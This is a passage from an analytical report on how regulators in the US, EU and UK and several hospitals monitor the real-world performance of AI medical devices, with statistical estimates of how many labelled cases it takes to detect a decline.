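The broadest duty is to report harmful events. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) objects that the reporting tool only has categories for malfunctions, injury or death. It suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and the hospital's patients. These fields would make reports more informative, but a decline in performance that nobody noticed would still go unreported.

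Manufacturers must also run a quality management system. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that under the FDA's quality rules, design changes after release trigger verification. A frozen model can lose accuracy even if its design doesn't change.

The FDA can demand more from individual manufacturers. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows it to order surveillance of a marketed device if, for example, a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The manufacturer proposes a plan and the FDA approves it, so an order could specify a metric, a margin and a number of labeled cases. But each order takes FDA staff time. Coleman and Pencina (2025) report in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to expand such surveillance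 significantly.

*Special controls*, requirements for a whole type of device, may be more practical. At a November 2024 meeting of the FDA's digital health advisers, Jessica Paulsen of the FDA cited an authorized sepsis tool whose special controls address risks such as bias and poor data quality. According to the minutes (FDA, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative-AI Enabled Devices*, 2024), such controls can include a plan for monitoring performance after release. Later products of the same type must meet the same controls, so the FDA doesn't need to issue a new order for each one.

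These powers cover only software that is legally a device. US law does not count certain decision-support tools as devices if the clinician can independently review the basis for their recommendations. A hospital may therefore rely on a risk score that no FDA monitoring rule covers.

### Guidance on evaluation and planned changes

Dolin and colleagues cite the FDA's 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as evidence that regulators want statistical validity. An international group of regulators wrote the document, and the FDA adopted it. Manufacturers should show that the software's output is associated with the clinical condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that the results are clinically meaningful in the intended patients. The guidance lists sensitivity, specificity and predictive values among its measures. It also encourages manufacturers to learn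 from real-world data after release, but sets no false-alarm rate, power or testing interval. The guidance supports the view that regulators want statistical evidence about a model, but it does not show that they already expect a series of valid tests after release.

A predetermined change control plan is closer to a formal test. In it, the manufacturer describes the updates it intends to make and the criteria they must meet. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that comply with it without a new submission. A plan for the head CT tool could require the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to exceed 85% on 500 new bleeds before the manufacturer releases a retrained version. The manufacturer would propose these numbers, and the FDA would review them.

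These plans mainly govern changes the manufacturer makes. If the manufacturer never updates the head CT tool, a plan that covers only updates requires no further tests, however much the hospital's patients change.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software addresses this problem more directly. It recommends that manufacturers who rely on monitoring to control a device's risks explain in their application how they will collect data, detect and investigate changes in performance, respond to those changes and inform users. The manufacturer still chooses the metrics and limits. The draft is not binding, and final guidance would also consist of recommendations.

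On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists the six topics:

- performance metrics
- methods and infrastructure for real-world evaluation
- data sources and quality management
- triggers for further assessment and responses to them
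- interaction between people and AI
- user experience

A useful answer on triggers must include a margin and error rates, because nobody can calculate how many labels a hospital needs without them.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The page also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years. The law firm notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the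 main guidance documents years after its 2021 action plan.

The FDA is considering rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. For example, software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke acts more independently than software that only reports a patient's risk of future heart disease. Riskier functions could need more monitoring, but Covington notes that the FDA does not say how much scrutiny to expect at each level.

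Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes the three forms of monitoring that the paper describes, which would detect different problems.

| Form of monitoring | Labels | Suited to detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-benchmarking against thresholds set in advance | Existing answers to a test set | Changes in the software | Changes in patients and care |
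| Clinicians' review of sampled inputs and outputs | New clinician reviews | Errors in current patients | Rare errors, if the sample is small |
| Monitoring for drift and degraded performance | None for checks of inputs | Changes in patients, data systems or model components | Changes that leave the inputs the same |

Re-benchmarking reuses old labels, so it is easy to repeat. It has little use for a frozen classifier, which gives the same answers to the same test cases every time. It makes more sense for a generative product built on another company's *foundation model*, a general-purpose AI system that the other company may update. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such updates. Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, says in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that it suggested running a test every night to the FDA in October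 2024.

Nightly tests need a correction for repeated testing. If a device's answers vary at random and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged device will cause about 18 false alarms a year. The FDA also acknowledges that a foundation model may have seen the questions in a public test set during training. A good score would then be weak evidence of how the device will handle new patients.

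Clinicians' review of real cases comes closest to the labeled random samples that valid tests need, but it is expensive. Dale Webster of Google told the FDA's advisers in 2024 that large-scale monitoring of generative AI is slow and costly because the outputs need human judgment.

In a study that Nina Kottler of the company Radiology Partners presented at the same meeting, radiologists reviewed 3,000 AI-generated report impressions and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of them. By the usual formula, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 156 reviews, or 13 hours at an assumed five minutes each. Detecting a rise to 6% would take about 2,100 reviews, or 175 hours. If a requirement for "periodic review" doesn't specify what increase to detect, the amount of work it involves could therefore vary widely.

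The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency recognizes that these agents would need evaluation too. For premarket tests, the FDA suggests that expert reviewers, including language models, should be independent of the device maker and the model developer. The same independence would make sense for monitoring after release.

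### Trading premarket evidence for monitoring

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues that it should. A premarket study tests one version of a product on one group of patients, and the manufacturer has to pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the answer because it sells regulatory services to manufacturers and had lobbied for this exchange, but its point about the limits of a single study is sound.

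The exchange also moves some of the risk to patients, as the head CT tool illustrates, although it is not generative. Suppose a manufacturer must measure a sensitivity of at least 80% before release, and the tool's true sensitivity is only 70%. The tool would pass 1.6% of the time in a study with 100 bleeds, and 24% in a study with 20. If the invented hospital then installed it and labeled 100 bleeds a month, the alarm test for an 80% minimum would have a 70% chance of detecting the problem after the first month. By then the tool would have missed about 30 bleeds at that hospital alone, compared with ten for a tool with 90% sensitivity. If the hospital labeled nothing, it could not run the test, and the tool would stay in use.

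Enforcement is another weakness. Lenz writes that the FDA may need new legal authority for its monitoring ideas, while the premarket proposals appear to fit within existing processes. The agency could therefore give up evidence it can already demand in return for monitoring it might be unable to enforce. Lenz adds that earlier FDA guidance allowed some questions about a device's effectiveness to wait for postmarket data, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

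In a defensible monitoring plan, the manufacturer would commit before release to a number of labeled cases, a non-inferiority margin, error rates and a date by which it must withdraw or restrict the product if the evidence is still inconclusive. The non-inferiority design suits this purpose because having too few labels would count against the product. Without such terms, a manufacturer that monitored badly would be less likely to find a problem.

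### Comments on the paper and the ECRI contract

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports rating devices by independence and harm but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber fears that a small difference in rating could lead to much heavier regulation, and that companies would design products around the boundaries between ratings. It wants postmarket controls to increase gradually with risk. It also prefers tests of specific clinical tasks to broad claims of "competency". Such tests would help monitoring because each task, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, can have its own error rate.

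Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, the head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, said the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which is meant to measure performance over time. Schabacker did not give the contract's value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals.

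ECRI has also expanded its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. These can alert hospitals to kinds of failure they had not considered. But estimating an error rate under the new framework will also require the number of cases each device handled and the correct answers for those cases. If ECRI publishes how many labels each hospital contributed and the smallest drop in performance those labels could detect, other hospitals can judge how much to rely on its results.

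### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, contains the most explicit statistical language of any binding rule discussed here. Every manufacturer must have a plan for post-market surveillance. Annex III requires the plan to include "suitable indicators and threshold values" for reassessing the device's benefits and risks, but the manufacturer chooses the indicators and thresholds. Manufacturers of devices in the middle and upper risk classes must also write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa and every year for classes IIb and III.

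Article 88 adds *trend reporting*. A manufacturer must report any "statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity" of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and may expose people to unacceptable risk. The manufacturer measures the increase against the frequency or severity it predicted for a stated period, and its surveillance plan must describe how it decides what is significant. This amounts to a hypothesis test with a baseline, but the regulation sets no significance level or minimum power.

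The test also depends on incident reports. The regulation's definition of an incident includes a deterioration in performance, but somebody has to recognize it. Suppose doctors at the invented hospital notice and report one in ten of the bleeds that the head CT tool misses. The manufacturer then receives about 12 reports a year at the normal sensitivity of 90%, and about 24 if sensitivity falls to 80%. The next table shows the chance of detecting this change with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

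| Data used | Expected number before and after the fall | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| One month of incident reports | 1 and 2 | 14% |
| Three months of incident reports | 3 and 6 | 39% |
| One year of incident reports | 12 and 24 | 87% |
| One month with all 100 bleeds labeled | 10 and 20 | 87% |

Labeling every bleed gives as much statistical power in one month as incident reports give in a year. A manufacturer can recover some of that power by combining reports from many hospitals, but it still can't tell an increase in errors from an increase in reporting. If training led a hospital's doctors to report one in five missed bleeds instead of one in ten, the number of reports would double even though the tool had not changed.

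The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements (Article 72). The data may come from the organizations that use the system or from other sources. Article 72 specifies no metric, threshold or error rate, but Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. A hospital could use the declared accuracy as the baseline for its own tests.

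Article 26 of the AI Act also requires hospitals and other organizations that use high-risk AI to monitor it according to the instructions and inform the provider of risks. A manufacturer that already has a surveillance plan under the medical device rules can add the Act's requirements to that plan instead of running a second system.

These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of August 2, 2027, for AI in products that need outside certification, which includes many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028. Under a separate proposal from December 2025, most of the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Manufacturers' obligations under the older medical device regulation are therefore firmer than those under the Act.

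### United Kingdom

New surveillance rules took effect in Great Britain on June 16, 2025, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. Manufacturers that supply devices in Great Britain must have a surveillance plan, report serious incidents within 15 days at most, and report statistically significant increases in other incidents. As in the EU, manufacturers choose the statistical method, and hospitals have no legal duty to run the surveillance system.

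The UK's medicines and devices regulator has also set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. In a call for evidence that closed in February 2026, it asked how responsibility should be divided among regulators, companies, healthcare organizations and individuals. The most practical UK document of 2026 for radiology departments is the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance on audits, although its instructions don't specify how many cases to include.

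### Voluntary standards

Two US frameworks recommend that organizations monitor AI, but neither is legally binding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 for AI in every industry. It recommends monitoring systems in use and planning how to respond to problems. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance for healthcare. It recommends ongoing quality monitoring, scaled to risk, and confidential reporting of safety events. Hospitals do not need to follow it to keep their accreditation.

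The next table compares the main frameworks by what a statistician would need to know before designing a test.

| Framework | Who must comply | Metric and threshold | Error rate | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US event reporting | Manufacturers and, for some events, hospitals | Individual harmful events or malfunctions | None | People who notice a problem |
| US change control plan | Manufacturers that use one | Proposed by the manufacturer | No general figure | Described in the plan |
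| US surveillance order | The manufacturer named in the order | Set in the approved plan | No general figure | Set in the approved plan |
| FDA discussion paper, 2026 | Nobody | Thresholds set in advance, without values | None | Test sets and sampled clinician review |
| EU device regulation | Manufacturers | Chosen by the manufacturer | "Statistically significant", without a level | Mostly incident reports and user feedback |
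| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers, once it applies | None | None | Users and other sources |
| Great Britain's 2025 rules | Manufacturers | Chosen by the manufacturer | "Statistically significant", without a level | Mostly incident reports and user feedback |
| NIST and Joint Commission | Nobody by law | Chosen by the organization | None | Chosen by the organization |

The right margin depends on the tool and how clinicians use it, which is a good reason not to write a single number into law. But a regulator could require every plan to state a metric, a margin, both error rates, and the source and number of labels, and leave the values to the manufacturer and its reviewers. Outsiders could then recognize a plan that could never detect a serious decline.

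### Who should monitor and who should pay

The American Hospital Association accepts that hospitals should support monitoring but argues that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". Hospitals often can't see how a model works, which makes its flaws harder to find. The association therefore wants vendor standards that include performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. It also warns that rural and other poorly funded hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI, and that many have not adopted AI tools for this reason. It suggests training, technical help and possibly federal grants.

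Manufacturers resist new general requirements. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, their trade group, told the FDA that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance. AdvaMed argues that duplicate or overly prescriptive rules could harm safety and innovation, and that no single approach suits every device. The last point is fair, but the claim about existing rules is less convincing because they can miss a decline in a frozen model's performance.

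Some physicians who run AI programs want hospitals to do more of the monitoring. At the FDA's 2024 meeting, Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego proposed shared responsibility, with hospitals in charge of local testing and monitoring. Asked whether poor results at one site should lead to a recall everywhere, Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham suggested that the FDA consider assigning duties to the organizations that deploy AI. A tool can fail at one hospital because of that hospital's scanner settings, which the manufacturer may not be able to see or change.

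The FDA would have difficulty imposing such duties because, as the agency's Sonja Fulmer told the meeting, it oversees only manufacturers. Thomas Maddox, another participant, warned that heavier monitoring requirements could widen the gap between large hospitals and small or rural ones. If every hospital had to label 5,060 scans to detect a five-point fall in sensitivity, a hospital with a tenth of the invented hospital's scan volume would need more than two years to collect them.

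Coleman and Pencina propose a voluntary system in which hospitals share the work. Manufacturers would periodically retest some devices on the labeled data from their premarket review, less and less often if the results remained stable. Reusing the labels would save hospitals money. For other devices, software would gather errors, safety events and signs of degradation from electronic records. A registry would compare summary results across hospitals that use the same device and alert the FDA, the manufacturer and the hospitals to problems. The FDA would set broad goals, and hospitals, manufacturers and technology companies would run the system.

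The registry is the strongest part of this proposal, because it could show whether a decline affects every hospital or only one. Its choice of devices is weaker. Coleman and Pencina focus on "unpredictable" devices, which can give different outputs for the same input. Frozen classifiers would therefore usually fall outside the new surveillance, even though some of the frozen systems Kopanitsa followed lost accuracy or calibration.

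Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to participate voluntarily to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputation. But a manufacturer that suspects its product performs badly has the same motive to avoid collecting the evidence. Coleman and Pencina also have not settled who would pay, since they list financial models and incentives among the next steps.

Independent organizations such as ECRI, or the registries that radiologists already run, could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the cases, hiding the tool's answers from reviewers and publishing the results. They would still need hospitals to supply patient records and someone to pay the clinicians who label them.

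The manufacturer should pay for most of the labels because it can spread the cost of monitoring over the many hospitals that buy its product. Hospitals should supply the cases and investigate local problems because they have the patients' records and know when their own equipment or care has changed. Neither side should have sole control over the margin or the choice of cases. If ten hospitals pooled their scans, labeling the 5,060 needed for one test would cost about $1,900 to $14,600 per hospital at the reading speeds and pay assumed earlier, although a pooled test could miss a fault that affects only one of them.

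## What monitoring programs do in practice and what limits them

Most US hospitals with predictive AI say they monitor it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), the ASTP brief behind the 79% figure, reports that 58% of these hospitals evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after putting them into use. Another 20% did so for some or a few, and 18% said they didn't know, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed responded, and a single evaluation soon after installation counted the same as a weekly test. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports 58.1% from the same survey, which matches the share for all or most models.

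The number of tools to monitor is growing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Hospitals with at least one use reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 listed uses. The study covers adoption and the source of the tools but not monitoring, so it doesn't update the 2024 figures. Details of what hospitals measure are available only from the few programs that have published their methods.

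### Control Tower at the Mayo Clinic

Faust and colleagues monitored Control Tower, a palliative-care model, without labels showing whether patients went on to receive palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs, such as laboratory values and vital signs, and ran about 80,000 times a day for inpatients at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota. The team monitored the inputs, the predictions and the number of times the model ran.

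A dashboard compares the past two weeks with the training data, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for predictions and numerical inputs and a chi-square test for yes-or-no inputs. It also charts each input since release and colors the chart red if a test at the 5% level finds a change. If nothing had changed, about six of the 126 charts would turn red by chance. The two-week comparison uses a sample of about a million predictions, so even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The team therefore relied on judgment. Four people took monthly turns checking the dashboard and emailed the others about any shift, and the group decided whether to act.

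The checks showed that troponin tests were gradually disappearing from the model's inputs, because the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that wasn't linked to the model's troponin input. The team added the link. This was the only data shift among 14 problems in a sample log from 2019 to 2023. Most of the others were IT faults, such as a server reboot that nobody had announced to the team.

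Faust and colleagues also agreed on what to tell clinicians. A yellow notice means that the scores may be unreliable, for example because they are a day old, and that clinicians can decide whether to use them. A red notice means that staff should not use the tool until the team has fixed it.

### The Mayo Clinic's radiology algorithms

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe a larger program at the same institution, covering 17 algorithms that Mayo developed itself to outline organs, measure volumes or process images. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week, and one that measures body composition accounts for about 8,000 runs. In spring 2024 the team began to write a monitoring plan for each algorithm, including an analysis of possible harms. For this approach, the team cites a 2025 review of monitoring systems by Feng, Xia, Singh and Pirracchio in *NEJM AI*.

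The program gets its labels from routine work. Radiologists accept, reject or send back the outputs of four algorithms, and for three algorithms the program stores the outlines that staff correct. Cook and colleagues don't report how many labels this produces or how accurate the algorithms are.

The most useful statistic has been the number of times each algorithm runs in a week. The team plots this number on a control chart with limits based on earlier years. The team also tests for changes in patients and scanner settings, and gets an alert when a new scanner model appears or a value falls outside the range seen before.

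The weekly count fell to zero for two algorithms. In one case, someone had changed the description of a type of MRI scan, so the scans no longer reached an algorithm that maps nerve fibers. Staff ran the algorithm on request until the team updated the routing rules. In the other case, a change in the IT systems had cut off an algorithm that outlines the prostate. Mayo retired that algorithm because another model could do the same job.

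A problem with an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck took longer to solve. The algorithm increasingly failed to produce any output, and specialists then had to draw the outlines themselves, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 minutes to 44. They reported many of the failures, but each looked like a separate problem. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. Only the annual review traced the failures to the large images and thin slices that new CT scanners often produced. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and developed a new model. A CUSUM would have suited this problem better than a running average, which dilutes a recent rise with earlier months of good results.

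### FAMOS, a simulation at two NHS trusts

FAMOS, the federated system that Luis and colleagues tested, has so far run only in a simulation, in which they fed 1,462 past chest X-rays through two commercial AI products. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

Eight readers in the study each reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions and accepted or rejected the AI's findings. These 1,440 judgments measure agreement with the AI rather than its accuracy. Every X-ray also had a radiology report, but the study didn't use the reports as labels.

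The researchers monitored the products' outputs by estimating how often each product should report a particular finding, such as a mass in the middle of the chest, given the patient's age and sex. They then used a CUSUM to check whether the odds of reporting it had doubled or halved. They set each alarm limit by simulation so that a stable product would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

There were four alarms, three for one product and one for the other. With a 5% false-alarm rate per chart, 80 charts would produce four false alarms on average. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some alarms may be due to chance. Even an alarm that was not due to chance would not show whether more patients had the finding or the product was reporting it wrongly more often.

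A separate check flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and most of these had quality problems, such as poor positioning. The count itself isn't very informative, because the method sets its limit just above the 90th percentile of the same images and so would flag nearly 10% of almost any collection.

At one trust, agreement with the AI rose over the ten sessions, from about 71% to 83% according to the study's model. The readers may have become less careful or learned that the product was reliable. Luis and colleagues note that they can't distinguish the two without knowing the right answers. They did not test any corrective action.

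### How the programs compare with the statistical proposals

Of the 39 sources in the 2024 review by Andersen and colleagues, only nine described methods that someone had tested or used in patient care. A third of the 39 were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Accuracy measures appeared most often, in 27 sources, but few authors explained their choice of method. The review does not report how many methods had a stated error rate or a justified alarm limit.

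The next table makes that comparison for the three programs above.

| Program | Formal tests | Stated false-alarm rate | Stated power to detect lost accuracy | Basis for the alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Tower | Inputs and predictions | 5% per input | None | Statistical significance, then team discussion |
| Mayo radiology | Run counts, patients and scanner settings | None | None | Earlier counts and development data |
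| FAMOS | AI outputs and reader agreement | About 5% per output chart | None | Doubling or halving of the odds |

The FAMOS output charts come closest to what Dolin and colleagues call statistically valid, because they have a stated error rate under a stated model. But none of the programs tests whether a tool's accuracy has fallen by a clinically important amount, the question that matters most to patients. Three programs are too few to represent all hospitals, and hospitals that publish their methods probably monitor more carefully than most.

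### Evidence that labels are the main obstacle

Dolin and colleagues say that effective, persistent monitoring is difficult because labels are scarce, and these programs support that claim. The programs detected missing data, broken connections and failed runs, all of which can be detected without labels. If one of their models had started to give plausible but wrong answers, the published checks might well have missed it. The programs' useful discoveries therefore don't show that labels are unnecessary.

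The average of Control Tower's predictions hardly changed in two years, and Faust and colleagues describe the tool as stable. But a model that had gone out of date could produce equally steady predictions.

Labels would also make alarm limits easier to set, because clinicians can judge how serious five more missed bleeds a month would be. Without labels, a team may see that an input has shifted but can't tell what the shift means for patients. Faust and colleagues note that one team member might dismiss a 5% shift in an input while another would want immediate action.

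Still, labels may be missing because of some other problem. Dolin and colleagues mention monitoring infrastructure but leave it to other researchers, and do not compare label scarcity with organizational causes.

### Nobody has the time or the job

Collecting Control Tower's missing labels would have taken almost no extra clinician time, because they concerned care that Mayo itself provided. Faust and colleagues had planned to collect them through a separate data pipeline, but the data team didn't have time to finish it before a clinical trial of the model began, and other work then took priority.

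These labels would have been flawed because a high score could itself lead to a consultation, but the team did not give this as its reason for leaving them out.

Unclear responsibility may be a wider problem. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI held more than one group accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Several groups can usefully check one another's work, and the brief compares the arrangement to risk control in banks. But 18% of hospitals can't say whether they monitor their models at all, and some of them probably have nobody in charge of monitoring.

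Basic monitoring takes little time once someone is assigned to it. At Control Tower's pace of five to ten minutes per tool, twice a week, checking nine tools would take about one and a half to three hours a week if nothing went wrong. Measuring accuracy is far more expensive: even with existing radiology reports, one test of the head CT tool for a five-point drop costs $13,000 to $14,000 by the earlier estimate. Free labels would remove most of that cost, but someone would still have to run the test and investigate the result.

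### Data that never reach the monitor

The people who monitor a model may not have access to patient outcomes, even when the hospital has recorded them. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes linking predictions to later clinical events as resource-intensive. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) names separate data systems as a possible limit on monitoring across organizations and calls for work on the privacy, technical and organizational issues.

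FAMOS shows how easily monitoring data can be lost. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted one trust's data after that period, so they had no results on image quality or AI outputs for that trust. Even if all of its X-rays had been labelled, the researchers would have had no AI outputs to compare with the labels.

Control Tower was also vulnerable to ordinary IT problems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when Mayo furloughed IT staff, faults that normally took a day to fix took up to a week.

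Even if clinicians reviewed cases at no charge, the hospital would still have to store the predictions, match them to the reviews and notice when either stopped arriving. Much of the hardest work would be done if each label arrived already matched to the right patient and prediction.

### No agreed limit and no authority to act

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care uses to prevent alarms that nobody acts on. Each monitoring plan specifies what staff will measure, when they will review it, who must respond if it changes and how. The framework covers whether a system runs properly, whether it performs accurately and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. An accurate tool can therefore be withdrawn if nobody benefits from it.

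Keyes and colleagues report that this is hard to put into practice in organizations with conflicting priorities and different definitions of success. Suppose the head CT tool's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 84%, and the hospital has labeled enough scans that nobody doubts the drop. The radiology department may want to keep the tool because it still speeds up urgent cases, while the safety committee may want to suspend it, and more labels can't settle that disagreement.

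Mayo's experience suggests that authority matters more when the choice is difficult. Retiring the prostate algorithm was easy because another model could replace it. The algorithm for arteries was still useful, so the team restricted the images it received instead of switching it off. Both decisions came from a program whose steering committee requires a yearly review of every algorithm. A hospital without such a committee might detect the same faults but leave the tools running.

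### Little reward for looking

*Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) argues that regulation and business models give too little incentive to evaluate how AI performs in real use. A hospital that gains nothing by finding a fault has little reason to pay reviewers, build a data pipeline or make anyone responsible for monitoring. On this account, the shortage of labels results largely from these weak incentives. Testing the head CT tool every quarter using existing reports would cost roughly $55,000 a year, which a large hospital could afford if a regulator or insurer required it.

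Outside researchers compared the Epic Sepsis Model's predictions with outcomes in a hospital's existing records and showed how many sepsis cases it missed. Those labels were imperfect, like all labels for sepsis, but good enough to expose a serious problem in a widely used product. Other hospitals that used the model could have made a similar comparison.

Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, writes that a health system which notices an error also has no obvious way to share the information more broadly. A hospital that pays for monitoring therefore protects mainly its own patients, even if hundreds of other hospitals use the same tool. Fang and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring mechanisms, which would shift some of the work from hospitals to vendors.

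The argument from incentives is convincing for head CT, where a hospital can buy labels. It is weaker where a hospital can't buy them in time. However much it pays, a hospital can't identify this week's interval cancers before they appear, or learn what would have happened without treatment to a patient whom doctors treated because of an alert.

### Vendors that disclose too little

Hospitals buy many of their AI tools from companies that reveal little about the tools. According to Richwine and colleagues, 88% of hospitals with AI used at least one tool from a third-party developer in 2025. Price cites a study of 903 AI devices authorized by August 2024, in which performance was reported by sex for fewer than a third of the devices and by age for fewer than a quarter. A hospital that suspects a tool's performance has declined for older patients may therefore have no baseline to compare against.

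Free labels would help most with this problem. A hospital needs only a tool's outputs and the correct answers to measure the tool's sensitivity, not the vendor's code, and it can build a baseline in its own patients soon after installation. The vendor's help would still matter for finding the cause of a decline or learning that an update had changed the software.

Mayo's monitoring also has gaps that secrecy can't explain. Mayo developed both Control Tower and its radiology algorithms, so its staff could examine the models and their training data. Control Tower still had no outcome labels, and the radiology program has published no measurements of accuracy over time.

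### Harm from how people use a tool

Some of the most harmful problems arise even when a tool's answer is right. Price cites an analysis of reports to the FDA in which most problems with AI devices were technical, but problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients. If an alert correctly identifies a patient with a bleed but goes to a radiologist who has already gone home, a label can show only that the alert was correct. IHI therefore recommends tracking a tool's accuracy and also whether clinicians use it as intended and act on its recommendations.
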